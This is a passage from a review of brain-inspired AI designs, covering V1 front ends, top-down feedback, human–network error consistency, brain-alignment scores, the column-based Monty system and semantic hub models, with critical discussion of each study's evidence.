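With eight inputs, $m = 1$ and an error of 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, the shallow network needs about $10^8$ units and the deep one about 700. This gap has the same cause as the empty neighbourhoods that Qian and colleagues had to fill. Dividing each input's range into tenths gives $10^8$ cells in eight dimensions but only 100 in two. Errors from lower steps carry upwards, but when the functions are smooth, these errors grow only by a fixed factor.

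Poggio and colleagues attributed the exponential saving in weights to local connections at every level, not to sharing templates across positions. Sharing reduces the number of weights further, but by a much smaller factor.

The theorem covers what a network can represent, not whether gradient descent will find the solution. It also applies only if the network's wiring contains the function's tree. If the true function combines $x_1$ with $x_5$ at the first step, the theorem does not cover a network that pairs neighbouring inputs. Nor does it establish that recognising objects has this form, though pictures seem to suit the assumption, since objects consist of parts that consist of smaller parts.

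### Adding a model of early vision

Standard convolutional networks copy the cortex only loosely, so some researchers have tried to match it more closely. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), Dapello, Marques and colleagues compared existing networks with recordings from the primary visual cortex (V1) of monkeys. Networks with a layer that matched V1 better were harder to fool with adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image, often invisible to people, that are calculated to cause a mistake.

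This correlation might come from some other difference between the networks, so Dapello and colleagues built V1 features into a network. Their VOneNets replace the first layers of an ordinary convolutional network with a fixed block, and training changes only the layers after it. The block has striped filters with angles and sizes taken from measurements of V1, outputs modelled on both simple and complex cells, and random noise that grows with a unit's activity. The DiCarlo Lab, where the work was done, reports that VOneNets kept high accuracy on ImageNet and, on a combined test of adversarial attacks and common corruptions such as blur, beat the networks they were built from by 18% and the best methods of the time by 3%.

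Comparing each VOneNet with its own base network is a reasonable control, and the gap was large. The gain over methods that did not model V1 was much smaller, which suggests that other kinds of training could provide most of the same robustness. The block also combines several features, and Dapello and colleagues found that all of them contributed, including the noise, which is a property of neurons and unrelated to how the cortex divides its work. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) extended the approach to the stages of vision before the cortex and again reported better performance on corrupted images.

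### Reusing old concepts to learn new ones

Besides robustness to corruption, generalisation includes learning a new visual category by comparing it with familiar ones. For example, someone who has seen zebras and giraffes can recognise an okapi from a short description.

Joshua Rule and Riesenhuber tested this idea in 2021 on a standard deep network that had already learned many object categories. They taught it new categories by training a simple classifier on either the network's responses for the categories it already knew, where an okapi might register as partly zebra and partly giraffe, or more general features from earlier layers. Classifiers using the known categories could learn a new one from as few as two positive examples, while those using the earlier features needed significantly more to perform comparably.

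Rule and Riesenhuber compared layers of the same network, so the two classifiers relied on the same prior training and differed only in which layer they used. The result supports reusing knowledge from the top of a visual hierarchy. It provides little evidence about whether the hierarchy has to resemble the brain, because the network had no special brain-like part. The network had also been trained on a very large number of labelled photographs before the classifiers learned from two examples.

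### Feedback from higher areas

An ordinary convolutional network passes signals only upwards while it processes an image. The brain also has many connections from higher areas back to lower ones, which mostly adjust the strength of existing activity rather than start it.

Tugsbayar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences*, built this into networks that process sights and sounds together. Each network had four layers named after visual areas and three named after auditory areas. A layer that receives feedback $h_{\text{above}}$ from a higher one multiplies its own input by

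$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_m h_{\text{above}} + b_m) + 1$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so $m$ is never below 1. If the layer's input is 0.2 and $m$ is 2.5, the result is 0.5. If the input is 0, the result is 0 however strong the feedback, so feedback can only amplify a signal already present in the input.

Tugsbayar and colleagues used brain scans to decide which areas to connect, and measurements of human brain tissue to decide the direction of each connection. In the resulting "brainlike" network, visual areas drive auditory areas, and auditory areas send feedback to visual ones. They compared it with a network that reversed this relationship, three networks with randomly assigned directions, and later a "drive-only" network with no feedback. All had about 280,000 parameters and the same connections, but differed in the connections' direction or type, which comes close to a matched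 baseline. The researchers trained each network ten times from different starting weights.

The networks had to identify handwritten digits while hearing spoken ones. Some images were ambiguous between two digits, and the spoken digit was the correct one. Other images were clear but were paired with the wrong spoken digit. The networks were not told which case applied. In another set of runs, the roles were swapped and the networks had to identify the spoken digit.

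The brainlike network favoured vision. It soon learned to ignore misleading sounds but was slow to use helpful ones. When an ambiguous image came with a sound that matched neither reading, it followed the image from the start of training, while the other networks did so only later. On the listening task, only the brainlike network and one of the random networks learned to use the images. People also tend to favour vision when sight and sound conflict.

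The advantage in accuracy mostly vanished when the researchers let the feedback weakly drive the lower layers as well as amplify them, a change that some recordings from neurons support. The weaker networks improved, in some cases greatly, and the drive-only network did about as well as the brainlike one. But the brainlike network still favoured vision in every condition, whereas the drive-only network's preference varied with the task and the starting weights.

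In a final experiment, the networks were trained on all the tasks at once, with a signal indicating whether to report the image or the sound. The brainlike network learned to ignore misleading sounds faster than any other, including the drive-only network, but it was slower to ignore misleading images. Tugsbayar and colleagues explain that the spoken digits were fewer and easier to learn, so networks tended to rely on them too much, and a bias towards vision protected against this. If so, the same bias would presumably hurt performance if the images were easier to learn.

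The journal's editors call the benefits reported by Tugsbayar and colleagues "modest but meaningful" and the evidence solid. The experiments did not test whether the networks generalise better to new kinds of input. The conflicting pairs were new, but they had no right answer. The clearest effect was on how the layers specialised. In the brainlike network, visual layers reliably specialised in images and auditory layers in sounds, although all were trained with the same loss. In the drive-only network, the layers' specialisation varied between runs, and in one random network the layer named after V2, a visual area, specialised in sounds.

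### A larger blueprint and a small test

*A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* combines several of these ideas. Separate encoders would process images, speech and text, and a shared space would hold their results in a common format. A router would choose which encoders to use, and higher modules would send predictions back down to be checked against the input. The system would treat a mistaken output as a provisional guess that feedback could correct.

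The paper's experiment uses text and tests only the idea of specialised parts. Prerna Luthra, who wrote the paper, ran 200 short prompts on four topics, including vision, through the language model Mistral-7B and recorded the activity of one middle layer. Luthra then trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a pattern of activity as a short list of active features. One autoencoder with 1,024 features handled all the prompts. The modular version used four autoencoders, one per topic, with 256 features each, and the correct topic label determined which one handled each prompt.

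Luthra measured how consistently prompts on the same topic activated the same features. The measure for any two prompts is the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either. The average rose from 55.7% with the single autoencoder to 71.1% with the four specialised ones.

An obvious alternative explanation for this gain is that a smaller set of features leaves less room for two prompts to differ. Luthra trained a single 256-feature autoencoder on all the prompts as a control for size but did not measure its consistency, so the paper's claim that the gain holds at matched capacity is untested. Luthra also tested each specialised autoencoder on the same 50 prompts used to train it. Only 6.2% of features belonged to a single topic, against about 5% when the topics were assigned at random. The experiment included no task, so it provides no evidence about generalisation.

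### How people and networks cope with distorted images

A direct way to test whether networks see as people do is to show both the same distorted pictures. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) did this in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* with 52 networks and 90 people, who made 85,120 judgements in a laboratory. People and networks sorted the images into 16 categories, such as chair or dog. The 17 sets of images included sketches, silhouettes, rotated photographs and pictures with added noise.

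The networks included ordinary convolutional networks and vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, and every patch can exchange information with every other from the first layer. It therefore lacks the built-in local connections that the depth argument relies on, and its design resembles the visual cortex less than a convolutional network's does.

Transformers are less brain-like than convolutional networks but were more robust to image distortions, which suggests that brain-like structure is not the key to robustness. Even transformers trained on about a million images beat standard convolutional networks, and the best one, trained on 14 million, was more accurate than the human average on distorted images. Training data had a larger effect than architecture. Convolutional networks with standard designs reached similar accuracy after training on hundreds of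 millions of images, and some beat a transformer trained on only a million.

Other apparent gains also turned out to come from the training images. SimCLR networks, which learn without labels, did unusually well on some distortions, but Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained with labels did just as well when their training images were cropped, recoloured and blurred in the same way. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks relied more on shape and less on texture, as people do, but became worse at handling random noise and other large distortions, which suggests that robustness is not a single ability.

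Accuracy alone does not show whether a network sees as people do, because two observers can be equally accurate and fail on different pictures. Geirhos and colleagues therefore measured error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{o - e}{1 - e}$$

Here $o$ is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and $e$ is the share expected by chance. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time would agree on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5\%$ of images even if their mistakes were unrelated. If they agree on 95%, $\kappa$ is about 0.47.

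By this measure, the networks resembled one another far more than they resembled people. On 12 of the 17 sets, the errors of more accurate networks were no more human-like. On the other five, including sketches and silhouettes, the most accurate networks made the most human-like errors, and large training sets improved both accuracy and similarity to human errors.

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks make similar errors because they learn the same shortcuts from the same data. They tested this by comparing the errors of the network ResNet-50 with those of VGG-16, a different network trained on the same photographs, and of another ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted in the style of artworks.

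| Test images | Different design, same training images | Same design, different training images |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Stylised pictures | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Edge drawings | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Silhouettes | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Conflicting shape and texture | 0.59 | 0.27 |

In every case, two different designs trained on the same images made more similar mistakes than two copies of one design trained on different images, though the difference was slight for silhouettes.

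One objection is that huge image collections from the internet probably already include blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures, so the tests may not be out-of-distribution for networks trained on them. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six artificial distortions that should be rare even online. One replaces the image with small tiles made of other pictures. Others cover it with stickers or geometric shapes, or alter its brightness with a checkerboard of light and dark. The researchers compared 58 networks with 19 people, who had 2.5 seconds to look at each image instead of the 0.2 seconds allowed in the earlier study.

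The best networks matched the best people on three distortions and far outperformed them on the stickers, shapes and checkerboards. People did better than most networks on the tiled and "glitched" pictures, and better than all the networks on the strongest version of a distortion made of bent vertical lines. Training one network further on the distortions raised its accuracy on the stickers from 24.6% to 67.4%, so the altered images still contained enough information to identify the object.

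Error consistency with people ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older networks. Li and colleagues conclude that the best networks succeed by using strategies that people do not use, probably including clues from the background. Networks can therefore exceed human accuracy on out-of-distribution images without human-like vision. Those that did had large training sets and mostly general-purpose designs.

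### Whether resemblance to the brain predicts generalisation

A network might still gain from internal activity that resembles the brain's, whatever its design. Researchers usually measure this resemblance by showing the same images to a network and to a person or monkey. They then fit a simple weighted sum that predicts each brain signal from the network's activity:

$$r_{ij} \approx w_j^{\top} z_i$$

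Here $r_{ij}$ is the response of brain location $j$ to image $i$, $z_i$ is the network's activity for that image, and $w_j$ is a set of weights fitted on some of the images. The score is the share of the variation in responses to the remaining images that the prediction explains. Brain recordings are noisy, so researchers often compare the score with a ceiling, the share that a perfect model could explain. If half the variation is noise and a network explains 30% of the total, it reaches 60% of the ceiling.

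For years, networks that recognised objects better also matched neurons in monkey inferior temporal cortex (IT) better. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that this trend has reversed. On Brain-Score, a public benchmark, the match improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where they explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. More accurate networks matched the neurons less well. The best match came from a recurrent convolutional network with a VOneNet front end. This network had extra brain-like structure, but many others have since passed its accuracy.

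Linsley and colleagues tested hundreds of networks from a public library on an ImageNet test for which five people had set a human standard. 111 networks performed at the human level and four exceeded it. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched the monkey neurons no better than a small network from 2019. Among the less accurate networks, those trained on more data matched the brain more closely. Among the more accurate ones, no feature of design or training, including whether the network was convolutional or a transformer, explained the differences in how well they matched.

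Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a more favourable result using human brain scans in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*. Across 51 networks of four designs, those that better predicted activity in the visual cortex also had higher ImageNet accuracy. In higher-level areas, the typical network's predictions reached about 60% of the ceiling.

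They connect both trends to the local dimension of a network's activity. Each image is a point in a space with one axis for each number in its representation, and the measure asks how many directions the points near it spread out in. For a point whose $j$-th nearest neighbour lies at distance $T_j$, the estimate from its $K$ nearest neighbours is

$$\hat{m} = \left[ \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{T_K}{T_j} \right]^{-1}$$

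In high dimensions, most neighbours lie at nearly the same distance, so the logarithms are small and the estimated dimension is large. Networks with lower local dimension were more accurate and more similar to one another and to the brain.

This is limited support for brain-like design, because "generalisation" in the study means accuracy on ImageNet, the least demanding kind, and the link between accuracy and the match to the brain is only a correlation. Larger networks and training sets improved both, so the match may be a by-product of scale. The difference from Linsley and colleagues' result may come from the recording methods, since a brain scan averages over many neurons while an electrode can follow a few.

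The scores are also open to doubt. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) points out that very different networks receive similar scores, so the scores may not show which networks are more brain-like. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) finds that a good overall score can hide parts of the brain's response that a network fails to predict. It proposes judging networks against the parts of one person's brain response that can be predicted from another person's brain activity.

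Evidence about harder kinds of generalisation is thinner. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) cites a study by Hoak and colleagues of 118 vision networks, in which those more aligned with humans tended to resist adversarial attacks better, though the strength of the link depended on how the researchers measured alignment. In its own experiment on 12 vision-language models (see the section on semantic hubs), the paper reports that models closer to the early visual areas were better at resisting users who pressed them to accept false statements about an image. With only 12 models, many other differences between them could explain the pattern.

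Changing how a network is trained can bring it closer to human vision without changing its wiring. Linsley and colleagues asked people to mark the parts of a picture that helped them recognise it, then trained networks on ImageNet to rely on the same parts. These networks matched monkey IT neurons significantly better, and their sensitivity to adversarial attacks became more like that of people. Linsley and colleagues suspect that a less constrained network with the right data and objective could learn much of what designers now build in, such as recurrent connections. They find it harder to imagine how the map-like layout of the visual cortex, or the noise of its neurons, would appear unless a designer put it there.

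## Many copies of one learning unit modelled on cortical columns

Some designers of AI systems copy the cortical column, a narrow cylinder of neurons that runs through the thickness of the neocortex, because they believe the neocortex repeats this unit many thousands of times. If they are right, an artificial system might need only one kind of module, with a copy for each sensor. Monty, built by the Thousand Brains Project in California, is the first system to implement this idea fully. It learns objects from very few views and recognises them in new positions, but these abilities seem to come mainly from the geometry inside each module rather than from having many modules.

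### The case for a repeated circuit

In the 1950s, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle observed that the neurons in one column, which is about 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres wide, respond to the same small patch of a sense organ, such as a spot on the skin. Neighbouring columns respond to different or partly overlapping patches. In 1978 he proposed that columns all over the neocortex share one basic circuit, and that a region's job depends on its connections. On this view, the visual cortex handles sight because it receives signals from the eyes, and the same tissue would handle touch if it received signals from the skin. Specialised regions such as the face area are compatible with this proposal, since identical units can come to do different work when their inputs differ.

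Anatomy offers some support for the idea that the cortex repeats one basic unit. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (Granier, Wilmes and colleagues, 2025) states that the same components and patterns of connection recur across cortical areas with different functions and across mammalian species. But *The Generalist Brain Module*, a review of AI systems that repeat modules, cites Horton and Adams, who argued in 2005 that the column serves no specific purpose as an anatomical structure, and notes continuing debate about how similar columns are. Even identical wiring would not prove that every column performs the same computation.

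### The Thousand Brains Theory

In 2019 Jeff Hawkins and colleagues proposed the Thousand Brains Theory, in which each cortical column learns complete models of objects by combining what a sensor detects with how the sensor moves.

Suppose a person explores a mug in the dark with one fingertip. A single touch might reveal only a smooth curved surface, which a bowl also has. But the column that serves the fingertip also receives signals about the finger's movements, so it can record a rim in one place and a handle four centimetres below it. It stores these features at locations in a reference frame, a coordinate system attached to the object. The column learns a model of the whole mug although it senses only a small patch at a time. Columns for the other fingers and for the eyes build their own models of the same mug, which gives the theory its name.

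Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025), in *Hierarchy or Heterarchy?*, suggest how neurons might do this. In the deepest of the neocortex's six layers, some cells would track the sensor's location on the object, much as grid cells elsewhere in the brain track an animal's location in its surroundings, and others would track the sensor's orientation. Layer 4 would pair each feature with its location. Cells in layer 3 would represent the object itself, so their activity would not change as the sensor moved. The thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the neocortex, would rotate incoming signals to fit the object's reference frame. This would explain why people can read a line of text with their heads tilted.

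The theory conflicts with the usual account of the visual cortex, in which early areas detect edges and only later ones recognise objects. Hawkins and colleagues think that even columns in V1 can learn whole objects. They point out that higher areas receive some sensory signals directly, and that every column seems to send an output to parts of the brain that control movement. They also accept that ample evidence supports the hierarchy. Their anatomical evidence shows that columns could work in parallel, but not that a column in V1 contains a model of a whole object. Researchers have found grid cells in the neocortex, as the theory would predict, but cells that track an animal's place in a room may play no part in tracking a fingertip's place on a cup. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) calls the theory "influential, although controversial".

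### How Monty works

Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, published the first measurements of Monty, which takes its name from Mountcastle. Sensor modules convert raw input into messages, learning modules play the part of columns, and a motor system moves the sensors. In the experiments the sensor was a simulated camera that recorded colour and depth but saw only a small patch of the object at a time. Its sensor module produced messages of the form

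$$\phi_t = \{x_t,\; R_t,\; n_t\}$$

Here $x_t$ is the location of the patch and $R_t$ is the orientation of the surface, meaning the direction it faces and the directions in which it curves most and least. $n_t$ contains other features such as colour and the amount of curvature. All the modules exchange messages in this format, so engineers can add a new sensor or learning module without redesigning the rest.

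During training, Monty receives the object's name and rotation. The learning module converts each observation into the object's reference frame and stores it as a point with a location, an orientation and features. The finished model is a collection of these points. The module needs only one observation to store a point, and storing it doesn't change anything else.

To recognise an object, the learning module keeps thousands of hypotheses. Each one specifies an object, its rotation $R_k$, the sensor's location on it $x_k$, and a score for the evidence in its favour. When the sensor moves by $v$, the module updates the location in each hypothesis:

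$$x_k \leftarrow x_k + R_k^{-1} v$$

The inverse rotation $R_k^{-1}$ converts a movement through space into a movement across the object. For example, if the sensor moves four centimetres to the right, it moves sideways across an upright mug, perhaps onto the handle, but towards the base of a mug lying on its side with the rim to the left. The module compares the next observation with the points stored near each predicted location, and raises or lowers the scores accordingly.

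Monty is designed to give shape more weight than colour. A surface at the wrong angle lowers a hypothesis's score, whereas the wrong colour only fails to raise it. Recognition ends when one hypothesis leads the others by a set margin, or after a maximum number of steps, typically 500. If several rotations of one object stay tied for long enough, Monty reports that the object is symmetric.

The rotations themselves come from the first observation. For each stored point, with orientation $R_i$, the module calculates the rotation that would line the point up with the observed surface:

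$$R_k = R_{t=0}\, R_i^{-1}$$

Any rotation can therefore become a hypothesis, including one that never occurred in training.

Several learning modules can share their evidence by voting. Suppose one sensor is on a mug's rim and another is five centimetres lower. The first module calculates where on the object the second sensor would be under each of its stronger hypotheses, and sends each location with a score. The second module then raises the scores of its own hypotheses that are close to those locations. Two modules that both give high scores to "mug" reinforce each other only if their locations on the mug are also consistent.

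Learning modules can also direct the sensor. A module aligns the stored models for its two leading hypotheses and finds the point on the first that is farthest from the second. If the first is a mug and the second is a soup can, that point is on the handle, so the motor system moves the sensor there.

### Recognising household objects

Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty in simulation on the YCB set, a standard robotics benchmark of 77 household objects. Monty learned each object in 14 rotations, which correspond to the faces and corners of a cube, and the researchers then tested it under different conditions.

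| Test condition | Objects named correctly | Median rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations from training | 98.6% | 0° |
| Added sensor noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New random rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new rotations | 88.1% | 6° |
| Noise, new rotations and every surface blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The noise included errors of about two millimetres in each measured location. None of these changes occurred in training, so the results are a form of out-of-distribution generalisation. The design should produce these results, because the module calculates an object's rotation instead of learning what the object looks like from each side, and wrong colours cannot count against a hypothesis. The colour rule also helps to explain why Monty's evidence scores grouped objects by shape. Cups without handles scored more like one another than like the mug, and a yellow cup scored very differently from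 a yellow sugar box.

Goria (2026), an outside researcher, roughly reproduced Monty's accuracy in a different simulator in *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation*. Monty recognised 220 of 231 presentations (95%) in familiar rotations, compared with the project's published figure of 98.3%. With noise and random rotations, it recognised about 87%.

A sensor that followed the surface like a finger, tracing edges and ridges, recognised more objects in fewer steps than one that moved at random from a fixed viewpoint. Letting the finger-like sensor also move to test hypotheses raised accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and reduced the median number of steps from 30 to 28. These gains were small because the sensor could already explore the whole object.

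Monty can learn and recognise objects with a single learning module. Adding modules that voted with one another substantially cut the number of steps it needed but left accuracy about the same, so the extra modules made it faster without improving generalisation. They did not necessarily reduce computation, because each one has its own hypotheses to update.

### The comparison with vision transformers

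Leadholm and colleagues also compared Monty with vision transformers, the image networks from the previous section that did well on distorted pictures. To make the comparison fairer, they fixed Monty's sensor at one viewpoint and turned off its hypothesis-testing movements.

After one view of each object, Monty correctly identified about 50% of objects in new rotations, compared with about 30% for a transformer trained from scratch. Chance was 1.3%. After eight views Monty reached 88%, though its average rotation error was still 46 degrees. A transformer that had first trained on 14 million photographs identified objects about as well as Monty but was much worse at estimating their rotation. A transformer that saw the training images only once, as Monty did, stayed close to chance.

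In another test the systems learned the 77 objects one at a time and never returned to earlier ones. Monty's accuracy fell only slightly, as similar objects became easier to confuse, while the transformer suffered catastrophic forgetting. Monty gives each object its own reference frame, so a new object cannot overwrite an old one. Its memory grows as it learns more objects, but Leadholm and colleagues note that after all 77 it had about 4 million parameters, against 86 million for the transformer. The computation needed for recognition also grows in proportion to the number of known objects. The researchers did not test a simple alternative, which would be to store the pretrained transformer's representation of each view and look up the closest match. This would also prevent new objects from overwriting old ones.

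During training, Monty used about 34,000 times fewer arithmetic operations than the transformer trained from scratch, and 528 million times fewer than the pretrained one. *Major Milestone Alert*, the Thousand Brains Project's announcement of the results, reported the second figure as "eight orders of magnitude more efficient".

Nearly all of the gap between the two ratios comes from pretraining. The transformer trained from scratch processed $77 \times 14 = 1{,}078$ images 75 times, or about 81,000 images in total. Pretraining processed 14 million images 90 times, or about 1.26 billion, which is roughly 15,600 times as many. Multiplying 34,000 by 15,600 gives about 530 million. (The paper prints the smaller ratio as "34,0000", but this arithmetic implies 34,000.)

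The headline ratio therefore counts all the computation used in pretraining toward learning 77 objects, although engineers can pretrain a network once and reuse it for many tasks. It leaves out the computation used by the simulator that supplied the views, and it covers only training. Monty was also more accurate than the transformers for a given amount of computation during recognition, but that advantage would shrink as Monty learned more objects.

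The transformer is also far from a matched baseline, because it had to learn from pictures how objects look when they turn, while Monty had surface orientations calculated from depth and exact rules for rotating them. Leadholm and colleagues say they did not aim to prove Monty superior to all other learning systems, and they acknowledge closely related work in robotics. Robots have long located themselves on a map by keeping many hypotheses about their position and updating them after each movement. In 2014 Browatzki and colleagues used a similar method, in a single undivided system, to recognise objects held by a humanoid robot. Comparing Monty with a system of that kind, given the same depth data, would show whether the column-like design adds anything beyond the geometry, but the 2025 experiments do not include this test.

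### Objects with parts and objects that move

The YCB tests involve single, rigid objects, so they cannot show whether Monty handles new combinations of familiar parts. Hawkins and colleagues theorise that when a person looks at a mug with a logo, one column recognises the logo and passes its identity to a column in a higher area, which stores "logo" as a feature at certain locations on the mug. Learning a new combination of a familiar logo and a familiar mug would then require only new links between two existing models. The columns would learn these links location by location, because a logo can bend or change size partway along.

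When the Thousand Brains Project met in January 2026, Monty had not yet passed a published test of this ability. The project's *Brainstorming How to Demonstrate Benefits of Compositional Models* (2026) describes a discussion of whether to write a paper on the subject or continue development. Another project page, *Figure out Performance Measures and Supervision in Heterarchy*, lists ways to train and score such a system as work still to be done.

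Work on movement is at a similar stage. The Thousand Brains Project's *Object Behaviors* proposes a second reference frame in each learning module, which would store changes at locations instead of fixed features. A module that had learned how a stapler opens could recognise the same motion in an unfamiliar hinged object. According to the page, the project has implemented only the static part, and Goria knew of no implementation of the rest as of November 2026.

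Goria instead added the laws of motion for rigid objects to Monty. The test used four boxes that looked and felt identical but had a heavy ball hidden in different places. Ordinary Monty identified the box 25% of the time, which is chance. The new version lowered the evidence for any hypothesis that predicted a thrown box's flight badly, and after three throws it identified the box 79% of the time.

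Goria also ran the same physics in a separate module outside Monty. This module identified 68% of the boxes when it read Monty's hypotheses once, and 84% when it read them again after every throw. The difference between 84% and 79% could easily be chance. The external module needed about 240 simulated flights per trial instead of 50,000. Motion improved recognition whether or not the physics was part of the learning module, as long as it used up-to-date hypotheses. The result held for seven household shapes, on which the two versions scored 78% and 77%. When Goria withheld the labels, the system still sorted the boxes into the right four groups, but it split four versions of a mustard bottle into nine groups.

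*Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (Bose, 2026) proposes that Monty should also encode the order in which it encounters features. In a synthetic test, Bose's method distinguished all the objects that had the same features in different arrangements, while the comparison method performed at chance. But Bose's worked example of the existing approach adds up features regardless of their location, and Monty stores features at locations to avoid that problem. Bose left the YCB test for future work, and Goria used the same 77 objects and variations on them, so neither study shows how Monty would perform with thousands of objects or cluttered scenes.

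### General modules and specialised ones

Monty's learning modules start out alike and differ only in what they learn, whereas many modular AI systems have a specialist for each job. *The Generalist Brain Module* connects this difference to an older argument in cognitive science. In 1983 the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that parts of the mind consist of specialised modules with innate functions, and in 1986 the AI researcher Marvin Minsky described the mind as a society of expert agents. Evidence that one brain region can serve many functions later weakened the case for strict specialists. Some researchers now think the column may be the only kind of brain module that fits this evidence, because a general unit can take on whatever work its inputs require.

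Designers can repeat only a module's structure, or they can also repeat its weights, as a convolutional network does with its templates. Monty repeats only the structure, and each learning module stores its own models. Sharing weights makes a system smaller and lets every copy learn from what the others encounter, but what one copy learns can interfere with what another has learned.

Some of the more direct evidence that repetition helps generalisation comes from robots whose modules share their weights. Huang and colleagues reported in 2020 that a module trained in several simulated bodies could control bodies it had not been trained on. Such a robot may also recover after losing a limb, because the module at the stump receives different inputs and can change its role. Pedersen and Risi found in 2022 that modules could switch roles when their inputs were shuffled. Engineers could potentially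 train a small system and add more copies of the module later. *The Generalist Brain Module* describes such results as promising but finds that theory still lags behind them.

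## Semantic hubs that join the senses and language

Monty's learning modules cooperate by sending one another votes in a common format. A semantic hub instead connects every sense, and language, to one shared representation, which encodes the same meaning similarly whichever route it arrived by. The idea comes from the study of a brain disease. In small simulations, networks with a single hub formed better concepts than networks without one. Large language models develop something similar without being designed to.

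### A disease that erodes knowledge in every sense

The patients who drew ducks with four legs had semantic dementia. People with this condition may also fail to name pictures, understand words, use objects correctly and identify things by taste or smell (Hoffman, McClelland and Lambon Ralph, 2018, *Concepts, Control, and Context*). Many other abilities survive. *Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory* (Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues, 2004) describes patients who see normally, know where they are, remember strings of digits and speak fluently and grammatically, though they struggle to find words.

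This pattern contradicts the theory of the nineteenth-century neurologists Carl Wernicke and Theodor Meynert, who held that a concept is a web of direct links between memories in different senses, so that tasting an apple calls up its look and its name. If they were right, only widespread brain damage could destroy concepts, as Lambon Ralph (2014) explains in *Neurocognitive insights on conceptual knowledge and its breakdown*. Semantic dementia destroys them with damage centred on the anterior temporal lobes. By contrast, people with word deafness, which results from damage to a single sensory route, have trouble understanding a spoken word but can retrieve everything they know about the thing when they read the word or see a picture.

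The hub-and-spoke model, which Karalyn Patterson, Peter Nestor and Timothy Rogers set out in a 2007 review, accounts for both conditions. Separate brain areas, the spokes, store knowledge of how a thing looks, sounds, feels and moves, and of what people call it. The anterior temporal lobes form a hub that connects the spokes. In this model, word deafness results from damage to one route to the hub, and semantic dementia results from damage to the hub itself.

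### A hub in a small network

Rogers and colleagues had already built a working version of the hub in 2004. One layer of their network represented what an object looks like, with a unit for each feature, such as "is round". Another represented its name and statements about it, such as "can fly". A middle layer of 64 units connected to both and received no outside input. The connections ran in both directions, so each unit updated its activity repeatedly. To show the network a canary, the researchers switched on the units for its visual features. Activity spread to the middle layer and back out until it stopped changing, by which point the units for "canary" and "can fly" should have come on. Training compared the final state with the correct one and adjusted all the weights.

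The same middle units had to turn pictures into names, names into pictures and descriptions into both, so objects that shared many properties came to have similar patterns there. The researchers did not decide what these units should represent. The similarity between patterns helps the network generalise. If the picture of an unfamiliar bird produces a pattern close to those of other birds, the network will activate "can fly" although nobody has taught it that this bird can fly.

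The researchers then removed connections at random to imitate semantic dementia. The damaged network made errors like those of patients, who lose knowledge of specific properties before general ones. The network probably kept the features common to most animals longer because many similar patterns support them, while a duck's distinguishing features depend on small differences that damage soon blurs.

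That last result may be fragile. Guest and Cooper (2012), in *Semantic Cognition*, rebuilt the network and trained it on an equivalent set of 48 objects. The healthy version worked as before, but when they removed between 10% and 70% of its connections, its most common naming error was to confuse living things with artefacts, such as calling a horse a car. Patients almost never make this error, and they can still sort pictures into animals and artefacts late in the disease, an ability the rebuilt network lost. Guest and Cooper conclude that the model can produce patient-like errors but does not necessarily do so, and that the original description leaves too much unspecified. The original simulation therefore supports the claim that a hub can learn concepts better than it supports the claim that losing one explains the disease.

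### Why a hub should help transfer

Part of the argument for a hub is that it can reduce the number of links needed. Connecting $n$ sources of information directly to one another takes $n(n-1)/2$ links, whereas connecting each of them to a hub takes only $n$. For six sources, such as vision, hearing, touch, taste, smell and language, a hub reduces the number of links from 15 to six.

The larger saving is in experience. Suppose each source $i$ has an encoder $e_i$ that turns its signal into a hub state, and a decoder $d_i$ that turns a hub state back into a signal. Then any source can call up any other:

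$$x_j \approx d_j\big(e_i(x_i)\big)$$

A person may have smelled a fox while looking at it, and on another day seen a picture of a fox captioned "fox", without ever encountering the smell and the word together. With direct links between modalities, the smell can call up the word only through vision. With a hub, both experiences have taught the person to map the fox to the same hub state, so the smell can call up the word from there. This is a kind of compositional generalisation, in which the learner combines an encoder and a decoder that it has never used together.

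However, the hub must represent the fox with a single state, and some chain of joint experiences must connect every source to the others. The second requirement resembles the linking condition that Schug and colleagues found for modules in general.

A hub also provides a single place to attach new knowledge. Jackson, Rogers and Lambon Ralph (2021), in *Reverse-Engineering the Cortical Architecture for Controlled Semantic Cognition*, give the example of a person attacked by a wolf in the woods. That person should infer that a different wolf on a farm is also dangerous. If the person links danger to the hub state for wolves, a howl, a photograph or the word "wolf" will each bring the danger to mind.

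Finally, a hub can learn similarities that no single sense reveals. A pear is shaped more like a light bulb than like an orange, so a learner must combine shape with taste, smell and feel to group the two fruits together.

Hubs also have disadvantages. A hub is a bottleneck, so the other senses cannot use any detail that it drops. As semantic dementia shows, damage to the hub affects everything connected to it. When there are only two sources, a hub needs more links than a direct connection.

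### Comparing seven designs

Jackson and colleagues tested whether a single hub is the best arrangement by comparing seven small networks that had the same number of units and connections and differed only in which units connected to which.

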